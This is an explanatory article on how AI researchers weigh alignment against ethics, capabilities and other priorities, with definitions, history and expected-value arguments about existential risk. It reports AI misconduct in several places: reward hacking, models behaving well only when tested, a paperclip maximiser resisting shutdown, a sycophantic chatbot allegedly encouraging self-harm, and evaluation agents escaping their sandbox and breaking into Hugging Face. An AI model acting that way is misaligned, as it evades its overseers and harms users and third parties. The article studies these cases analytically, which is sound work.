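# How AI researchers should weigh alignment against other priorities: the dispute over risk and ethics

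## The question, and the two research communities that dispute it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how to divide their effort among keeping future AI systems under control, reducing the harm that AI does now, advancing science, and pursuing the benefits AI could bring. A researcher in machine learning (software that learns from data) who had a free year could study whether the tools employers use to sort job applications mark down women or older applicants. She could instead study whether advanced models deceive engineers by behaving well during testing and differently afterwards. Or she could work on a better training method, which might help a hospital read scans and would also help anyone else who trains a model, for whatever purpose.

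The projects require much the same skills, so a researcher really can choose among them. A biased hiring tool keeps people from getting jobs this year. Deception by a model could matter enormously once people can no longer check everything it does, though it matters little until then. A better training method seems clearly beneficial unless faster progress is itself dangerous, as some researchers believe.

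Besides working time, people are dividing foundation and company budgets, a fixed number of conference slots, and the attention of legislators. A legislator who gives AI one afternoon will hear about some problems and not others. Some people rank competition above all of this. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions, describes a "tech right" that champions American dominance in AI and fears that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Companies also compete with each other commercially. People who put competition first object to restraints on building AI, whether the reason is bias or extinction, rather than proposing another research topic.

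### What the words mean

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. That last case is the difficult one, because such a system could produce work that nobody can check. Anyone can check whether a model booked the right flight, but very few people can check a proof of several hundred pages.

Alignment is one part of AI safety, the effort to prevent severe accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced AI. The researchers who work mainly on AI safety make up the safety community. The term can mislead outsiders because its meaning has changed. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a guide written during the quarrels of 2023, "AI safety" used to refer to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. A year later, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared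 the term to "election integrity", because everyone is in favour of it but its meaning depends on the speaker.

AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, labour, privacy and power in AI systems as people build and use them now, and the ethics community is made up of researchers who work mainly on those subjects. (The label is a little unfortunate, since preventing a catastrophe is an ethical aim too.) They focus mainly on present harms, the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance or injury to users. Capabilities research, which includes the better training method, aims to make AI systems able to do more.

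An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category includes cases where everyone survives, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. "Extreme risks" is a wider term for possible AI catastrophes on the scale of mass death or worse.

None of these definitions settles whether the developers' intentions are good, and the hiring tool shows why that matters. Suppose an employer asks for software that finds applicants like the ones it hired before. If the employer passed over women for twenty years, the software will pass over them too, and it will still be aligned with what its user asked for. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers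 trace it to institutions and histories that the system reproduces at scale, and ask whose interests the objective serves. Both diagnoses can be correct about the same tool, but they lead to different repairs. A safety researcher would rewrite the objective, and an ethics researcher would also want to change who sets it and who can appeal against the result.

### Where the safety community came from

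Worry about controlling very capable machines began mostly outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known academic form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a term for AI that exceeds human intelligence across the board. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, Bostrom reasons that because the possible outcomes range from wonderful to catastrophic, alignment research has to come before the system is built. Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause extinction. Much of the funding for this work came from effective altruism, a movement that first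 focused on global poverty and later shifted much of its attention to AI and other large-scale disasters, as Texas Public Radio recounts.

The worry reached the mainstream of the field in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, then a volunteer-run organisation concerned with existential risk, held a conference in Puerto Rico and afterwards published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counted more than 70 scientists and safety researchers at the launch. The Future of Life Institute's page now shows 11,251 signatures. Within days of the letter, Elon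 Musk announced 10 million dollars for research grants in the same spirit, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed the letter, as did Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. LeCun has since spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger as exaggerated, and Huang now campaigns against any slowdown. They could probably all agree on one text because it did not require them to give anything up. The signatories recommended more research of a certain kind but did not say how much more, or what anyone should give up for it, and researchers are now divided over this question of allocation.

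Andrew Ng raised it a few weeks later. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle and overcrowd Mars hundreds of years from now, and the problem would be pressing then, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was more worried about AI displacing workers. A year later he told an audience in San Francisco that he didn't object to committees on killer robots as long as he didn't have to sit on one (Fortune, 2016).

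People usually quote the remark as a claim about distance. It contains a second claim, that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet, and someone can reject the second while accepting the first. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in effect did so. The group, which came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set superintelligence aside. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and they illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

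- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into a socket.
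- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer writes down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that is right but impractical to check often. The remaining problems arise in the learning process, even when the objective is correct.

The vase shows why these problems need research as well as care. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in an office that it might break. The designer might instead penalise change in general, by subtracting from the robot's reward some measure of the distance, *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), between the room's state at a later moment, *s*ᵢ, and its state at the start, *s*₀. The robot will then leave the vase alone, but it will also resist changes made by other people, because a colleague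 who moves a chair increases the distance too. A better idea is to compare the actual room with the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still. This no longer penalises the robot for the colleague's changes, but standing still can itself do harm, for example if the robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Both approaches also depend on how the designer measures distance, since some measures treat a spinning fan as constantly changing and others treat it as not changing at all.

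Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security and fairness, and thought that arguments from extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. The paper was an effective reply to Ng because it gave ordinary researchers experiments they could start immediately. It was a weaker reply to Bostrom, because Amodei and colleagues listed open problems and did not claim to know whether methods that stop a robot from breaking a vase would also restrain a system more intelligent than its designers. The first author, Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

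### Where the ethics community came from

The ethics community has different origins, which Roytburg and Miller trace to critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the discipline that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Scholars in these fields already asked who benefits from a technology and who is harmed by it, and they could begin without a forecast about future machines. Fairness researchers in computer science supplied measurements. In *Gender Shades* (2018), for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph and found that it failed most often on darker-skinned women.

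Two conferences that began in 2018 gave this work a venue: the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now known as FAccT, and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists could publish at both alongside computer scientists.

A dispute at Google then made the community known to the public. Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. She and her co-authors argued, in the words of TIME, that the biases in these models came from a choice "to prioritize speed over safety". "Safety" here does not refer to risks from superintelligence. She refused a demand to take her name off the paper and lost her job in 2020; she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute,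 outside the large companies. After the episode, many ethics researchers also saw the companies' power over research as a subject to study.

### How the quarrel became public

The two communities could mostly ignore each other until 2023. A few months after the release of ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio began to warn of catastrophe, and thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Within days of the letter, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) sorted the industry into camps. Gebru criticized the warnings for blaming machines. In remarks reported by Fortune (2023), she said the idea that language models might come to think for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". The investor Marc Andreessen rejected both kinds of caution and urged everyone to build as fast as they could.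 Researchers were now competing for the attention of governments as well as for grants and conference slots.

The dispute grew sharper in the second half of 2026, partly because there was now a real example of loss of control. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and Amodei and other company heads called for a slower pace. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* is right that such warnings were years old, but this time they came from serving staff and followed a real break-in. Ng answered that extinction was "much more science fiction than science", as Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings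 ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports. Yet his position had shifted since 2015. By October, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he saw "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems", which is close to what Amodei and colleagues had said a decade earlier. Gebru, speaking in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), agreed with Ng that the companies were using fear to shape regulation in their own favour, but she said they wanted to escape liability under existing law, while he said they wanted to crush cheaper competitors. By then several sides had election money behind them, and President Trump had called the fears a hoax.

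The division into two communities can mislead, because many researchers belong to neither and a good many belong to both. Some reject the dispute altogether. Texas Public Radio describes a group that regards AI as a "normal technology" and dismisses visions of paradise or doom. Bengio, whose warnings helped to start the public dispute, now co-chairs a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. In The Standard's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, he asks people to separate what scientists know about the risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

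The published record is just as hard to divide neatly. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and found that 6,442, about 6 per cent, dealt with safety or ethics, even though three of the conferences specialise in such subjects. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 51 per cent had work that touched both fields. This is a generous measure of overlap, because it relies on keywords and counts an author as "mixed" after a single match from the other field's list. Co-authorship between the two communities is much rarer. The count also leaves out preprints, a common outlet for safety research at companies, so it may well understate the amount of safety work.

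## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean in this dispute

People often distinguish the two communities by time, with ethics researchers working on near-term problems and safety researchers on long-term ones. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, called the factions presentists and futurists. The dispute is partly about how much people today owe future generations, but these labels don't always fit. A safety researcher may fear extinction within ten years, while an ethics researcher may study today's software because of what it may do to her grandchildren's generation.

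In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone reviewed the definitions then in use and found that writers applied the terms inconsistently, sometimes within one definition. For instance, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy work defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with now, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced.

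### What the two words run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a researcher's choice of topic along four dimensions, each of which they treat as a spectrum. They distinguish whether she studies existing systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), immediate effects or much later ones (impacts), only effects that people already understand or speculative ones too (certainty), and effects of every size or mainly very large ones (extremity).

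Capabilities and impacts both concern time, which makes them easy to confuse. A hiring tool that marks down women is present-day software, but a woman it rejects at 25 may still earn less at 50, and later tools may learn from its decisions. A far more advanced system could do harm on the first day it is used. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers who lump the two dimensions together will overlook the lasting effects of current systems, such as entrenched inequality or changed expectations about privacy. They also think the two labels leave out the middle, and in 2020 they wanted more work on how AI might change whole sectors within five to ten years, and on systems well short of superintelligence. We are now within that period, and much of the current dispute is about such systems.

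People can choose the same research topic because of quite different beliefs. Someone who studies bias in hiring software may think that she owes more to people alive today than to people not yet born, or that society should help the worst off first. She may instead expect advanced AI to be so distant, or so hard to predict, that nobody can prepare for it. Or she may think that discrimination is as serious as any harm AI will ever cause. News of rapid progress should change her mind if she chose her topic because advanced AI seemed distant. The news matters for a different reason if she puts living people first, because fast enough progress would put those people at risk.

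Labels hide such differences, so researchers end up answering arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni denied that superhuman AI threatened humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had not assumed it was imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, which a survey about dates cannot settle.

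### Size, permanence and blame

Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that a tension between certainty and extremity drives much of the divide. Nobody has seen the largest possible effects, so researchers must accept weak evidence to study them, and those who insist on good evidence will mostly study smaller harms.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, sorts AI risks by size. Individual and local risks, such as bias in hiring, affect particular people or communities. Catastrophic risks affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, today more than 800 million people, but leave room for recovery, unlike existential risks. The scale counts people affected rather than people killed, so mass unemployment can qualify as a catastrophe. Some ordinary cases don't fit the scale well. If most large employers bought the same biased hiring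 tool, it might affect tens of millions of applicants, one at a time and in many countries, which is hardly local but far short of a tenth of humanity.

A harm's permanence is separate from its size. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards, so some researchers want to prevent even improbable ones. But small harms can be permanent too. A death is irreversible for the person who dies and for the family, although a company can still withdraw the product that contributed to it. It helps to ask both whether the victim can recover and whether anyone is left to correct the mistake, since an existential catastrophe rules out both.

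The communities also differ over blame. The remedy for an accident of the kind Amodei and colleagues wrote about is a better design. Remedying an injustice also requires holding someone responsible, and an injustice can happen even when the design works perfectly, as when an employer asks for more people like those he hired before. The categories overlap, since a builder who skips the inspection is responsible for the collapse even though he didn't intend it.

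### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

Existential risk also takes more than one form. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event in which humanity fails. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions wear down economies, governments and public trust until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

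Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the standard decisive case. Someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Nothing guarantees that a more intelligent system will have a more sensible goal, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system is switched off. The system therefore acquires computers, factories and energy, and stops people from interfering. Each gain in computing power makes it more capable, which makes the next gain easier, and nothing around it stops this growth. It kills people, without malice, because they might switch it off or because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

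Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario is set in 2040. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made public argument almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and criminals exploit insecure household devices. None of this is an existential catastrophe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer believe official announcements, so governments struggle to restore order, and each is too busy at home to help the others. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

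A single system starts the decisive chain and quickly reaches everything. In the accumulative chain, many systems each damage one part of society, and the damage becomes dangerous because the parts depend on each other. The remedies therefore differ. Kasirzadeh compares control of a possible superintelligence to nuclear non-proliferation, with central monitoring and strict rules. For accumulating damage, she wants many bodies to watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole banking system.

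An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that no earlier civilisation was as interconnected as ours, and she cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This answers half of the objection. The pandemic showed that a local shock can become global, but the world recovered from it, and the hypothesis requires a collapse without recovery. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. She replies that a model should be as complex as the world it describes, and she proposes monitoring and simulation. This is more a research programme than a result, since nobody yet knows where the critical thresholds lie. The trigger in her scenario is also rather abrupt. An attack that blacks out three continents would be a disaster in a healthy society too, so her scenario depends partly on one large event.

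The hypothesis still matters to the dispute. In 2023 Hinton told CNN that his worries were different from Gebru's, which he did not think were "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that Gebru studies could contribute to the outcome Hinton fears. But Kasirzadeh says that not every social risk has existential implications, so a researcher who wants to justify her work this way has to show how the harm she studies weakens something that other things depend on.

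### Whether to draw a line at catastrophe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, would rather not draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. On their preferred definition, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Bias, misinformation and invasions of privacy then count as much as bioterrorism does. They think many safety researchers would probably accept this definition if asked, but that people in the field often speak and act as if AI safety were only about catastrophic harm from future systems. They also reject limiting the field to the methods of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power.

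The two philosophers argue that a definition of the field should explain why existing safety research belongs together and should help to reduce harm. On the first point, they appeal to the continuity between smaller and larger harms. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models, and its methods are largely the same whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms. AI that permanently deprives people of political power would do so through the same damage to democracy that misinformation researchers already study.

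To show that their definition would reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. One ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent. Another counts only catastrophic harm from future systems, so it automatically passes over some useful projects and leaves the people who know about them out of political discussions. The third accepts only engineering methods and loses useful projects and expertise in the same way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that limiting the field to future catastrophes leads to gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that promised results for future models would count as doing safety research. They therefore want companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams, and funders to support work that never mentions catastrophe.

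The continuity argument holds for harms that share a cause. Filtering hateful text out of training data is much the same job as filtering out text about explosives. But other harms have no such counterpart. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test poses a problem that an auditor of hiring software does not normally face, since that software treats an application the same way whether or not it is being audited. Even if harms lie on a gradual scale, the fact that existential mistakes cannot be corrected is a reason to give them special treatment.

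Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison of communities is less persuasive, because it comes close to being true by definition. A community that funds whatever prevents the most harm will prevent more harm, provided it can tell which projects those are, and the two communities in this dispute disagree about which projects those are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A committee that ranked everything on one list might therefore favour that work even where a speculative project was better, and reserving some money for catastrophic risk could be a sensible precaution. They answer the worry that catastrophic risks would lose out by saying that work on such risks would lose only its automatic priority and could still earn priority on its merits, though they suspect it would not.

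The broad definition also leaves out part of what ethics researchers care about, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge. Suppose a government let software decide who receives a benefit, and the software made fewer mistakes than officials did but gave no reasons and allowed no appeal. Total harm might fall, but people could still object to being governed this way. Questions about power, legitimacy, and justice for those already harmed are not mainly about reducing harm. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss a project because of its label, but researchers would still have to divide their effort even if they treated the two fields as one.

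### Three hard cases

The biased hiring tool is already familiar. The other two cases need some telling, because the facts are recent and partly before the courts.

In 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They claim that ChatGPT validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts" (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). OpenAI denies the allegations and says he misused the product. A suit from July 2026 is closer to a case of flattery. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes what appears to be the same suit, in the San Francisco County Superior Court, and links it to GPT-4o. OpenAI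 withdrew that model, which critics had called overly agreeable, from its consumer app in February 2026. Several product liability claims over GPT-4o are now in a coordinated proceeding. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the allegations in one such suit, from October, as unproven and contested.

This case concerns both communities. An ethics researcher will ask why a company offered such a product to vulnerable people and who should be liable. A safety researcher will recognise a badly chosen objective. Developers tune chatbots partly on how people rate their answers, and if people like to hear agreement, the chatbot will tend to agree, even with someone who needs to hear the opposite. The cleaning robot that switches off its camera fails in a similar way.

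The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI ran them as agents, programs that take long series of actions on their own, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. It had disabled certain safeguards so the results would show what the models could really do. The agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face.

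On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into a limited set of its internal data. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to TechCentral.ie's summary of the investigation, *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents had been exchanging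 messages without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The damage was small. Hugging Face says the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind, and its investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The incident matters because the agents pursued their developers' goal using methods the developers had tried to rule out, and did so outside the laboratory. In 2020 most researchers would have called that a long-term problem. The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary products, since OpenAI maintains that their safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

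OpenAI says the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. California's attorney general, who sued the company on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). He alleges inadequate safeguards and at least 80 other incidents, though not necessarily 80 successful attacks. He is seeking an injunction and civil penalties, and no court has yet ruled on his claims.

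| | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot and self-harm | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current; model since withdrawn | Most advanced, partly unreleased |
| Impacts | Immediate, and over a career | Immediate | Immediate |
| Certainty | Bias known; individual cases hard to prove | Harm known; the chatbot's role disputed | Event known; its meaning for stronger systems disputed |
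| Extent | One applicant at a time, perhaps many in all | One user and family, with many more exposed | One platform, five customer datasets |
| Can the victim recover? | Often in part | Not after a death | Largely |
| Can others correct it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accident or injustice | Injustice, even without a malfunction | Plaintiffs allege a defective product; OpenAI cites misuse | Accident for OpenAI; avoidable wrong for California |

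The rows about time barely distinguish the three cases. All of them concern existing systems and harm that has already begun, yet the hiring tool clearly belongs to the ethics community and the break-in to the safety community. "Near-term" and "long-term" are therefore poor names for the dispute. Researchers can still use the capabilities row as a reminder to ask whether a safeguard that works on today's model will work on a stronger one.

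Certainty is a more useful distinction, but it varies from claim to claim within each field, so it is a mistake to call one whole field speculative and the other factual. The break-in clearly happened, but nobody knows how much it reveals about a system that could resist correction. In the lawsuits, too, a death is certain but its cause is disputed.

The distinction between accident and injustice also doesn't divide the cases cleanly, because one case can involve both, and each calls for a different remedy. Better training might make a chatbot less agreeable, but it would not settle whether OpenAI owes the Raines anything, and a court order to pay them would not show developers how to improve the training.

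The row about correction by others matters most for setting priorities. In each of these cases someone could still retrain the system, withdraw it or go to court, so researchers can learn from the harm and prevent the next one. They would not have that chance after an existential catastrophe, whether it came suddenly or built up over time. Extent also matters, but a harm to millions leaves more time to gather evidence if people can still notice and correct it.

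## The argument for putting extreme risks first

Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time, so some researchers think that preventing one should come before everything else. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI may cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The loss would be vast and irreversible.
3. The problem is neglected, meaning that it receives little effort for its size.
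4. Additional work now would lower the risk.
5. A researcher who is able to help should therefore give this work priority.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) supplied much of the reasoning about how much would be lost in an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) added estimates of the individual risks. Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) turned the reasoning into a formal argument about where money and careers do the most good.

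Public debate is mostly about whether a catastrophe is likely. But a researcher choosing a project also needs to know how much difference her own work would make, and she can't infer that from a high risk alone.

### How the numbers become so large

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everyone also prevents all future lives.

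Bostrom calculates that if a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each for about a century, then 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion) are still to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is then worth 100 million lives in expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability). Both figures are far larger if people settle other planets or if minds can run on computers. He proposes a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He doesn't treat the rule as absolute, since people have other moral aims too.

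Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which begins perhaps a century from now. More exactly, they claim that in the most important decisions we face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

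Greaves and MacAskill agree with the objection that the effects of our actions often fade or become unpredictable long before then. But they point to "persistent states", conditions that the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest case. Another is a dictatorship whose leader hands power to an AI built to preserve his ideology, since the AI could copy itself and would never die of old age. If someone can change the probability of entering such a state, the effect doesn't fade.

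They admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI, so they choose figures they consider cautious. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, although expert estimates tend to fall between 1 and 10 per cent. They also assume that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending would remove one hundredth of that risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. On their most restrictive estimate of the future, 10¹⁴ lives on Earth and none elsewhere, each 100 dollars then does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same 100 dollars spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025 lives, at about 4,000 dollars a life. Even if the estimate for AI were a thousand times too high, spending on AI safety would still do more good per dollar than bednets.

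### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's figures depend on the assumptions that future people count as much as living ones and that it is good for more people to exist. Many people reject the second assumption. They think it is terrible to kill someone, but not for someone never to come into existence. The argument still works without counting future people at all, as a hypothetical example shows.

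Suppose a researcher can join one of two projects. Project A will certainly save 100 lives. Project B will reduce the probability that everyone dies by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, project B saves 8,000 lives in expectation, 80 times as many as project A. If it reduces the probability by only one in a billion, it saves 8, and project A is better. To find the point where they are equal, write Δ*p* for the reduction in probability:

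8,000,000,000 × Δ*p* = 100, so Δ*p* = 1.25 in 100 million.

This calculation depends on how much project B lowers the probability of extinction, not on how high that probability is. If the risk is 50 per cent and project B lowers it by one in a billion, the researcher should choose project A. If the risk is one in a thousand and project B lowers it by one in a million, she should choose project B. The argument therefore gives her no reason to do work that wouldn't lower the risk, even if she is convinced that AI will probably kill everyone. A higher risk does strengthen the case for project B if the same effort always removes the same share of the risk, but someone has to show that it does. The choice can also depend on whether the reduction is one in a million or one in a billion, which is hard to tell.

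The figures in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* favour AI safety much less strongly when only living people count. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of them, and a billion dollars reduces its probability by one in 100,000, the money saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at 12,500 dollars each. Bednets save a life for about a third of that. But if the risk is 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, and the money still prevents a hundredth of it, the cost falls to 1,250 dollars a life and AI safety becomes the better buy. Both estimates of the risk are within the range that informed people defend. Counting future generations therefore matters because the argument then no longer depends on guesses of this kind.

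Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a case to governments that rests on the interests of the living. They consider disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 5 per cent for nuclear war and 3 per cent for engineered pandemics. Spread evenly, these give each American roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster within a decade. The rest of their calculation goes as follows:

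- A package of measures against all three dangers would cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years and, in their judgement, would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At 7 million dollars a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
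- Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves 646 billion dollars, of which about 517 billion benefits Americans who are already alive.

This argument is good for a government that already spends millions of dollars to save a life, but weaker for a researcher or donor, who can choose among the cheapest ways of doing good anywhere. Worldwide, the same reduction in risk would save at least 5 million lives in expectation, at about 80,000 dollars each, which is twenty times the cost of saving a life with bednets. With the reduction that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, 0.5 percentage points, the cost per life falls to 16,000 dollars. AI also accounts for at most 10 billion dollars of the total cost, so the average cost per life is weak evidence about AI work in particular.

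Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving longtermism out. A government that took it literally would accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. It might build underground colonies and pay researchers in dangerous fields large salaries to do something else, and cut pensions and parks to fund this. Voters would not put up with this for long. Other critics object to longtermism as an ideology. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, for example, Müller and Spielkamp say they want to discuss responsibility instead of "longtermist abstractions".

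### Probabilities without a track record

The first premise has some experimental support. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, the model still ran to the right. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. The error didn't matter because the model could easily be retrained. A much more capable system with a wrong goal might understand that retraining would stop it from reaching that goal, and so behave well until people could no longer interfere.

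Nobody has observed that last step, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Ord's 10 per cent is the product of two judgements, a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance that it then leads to catastrophe. The median answer in surveys of AI researchers, about 5 per cent, is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three they use.

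Most writers assume that humanity will survive and then ask what might go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what might save it. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes this reversal as a fresh way to think about the danger. If people's risk estimates differ depending on which assumption they start from, those estimates partly reflect the method.

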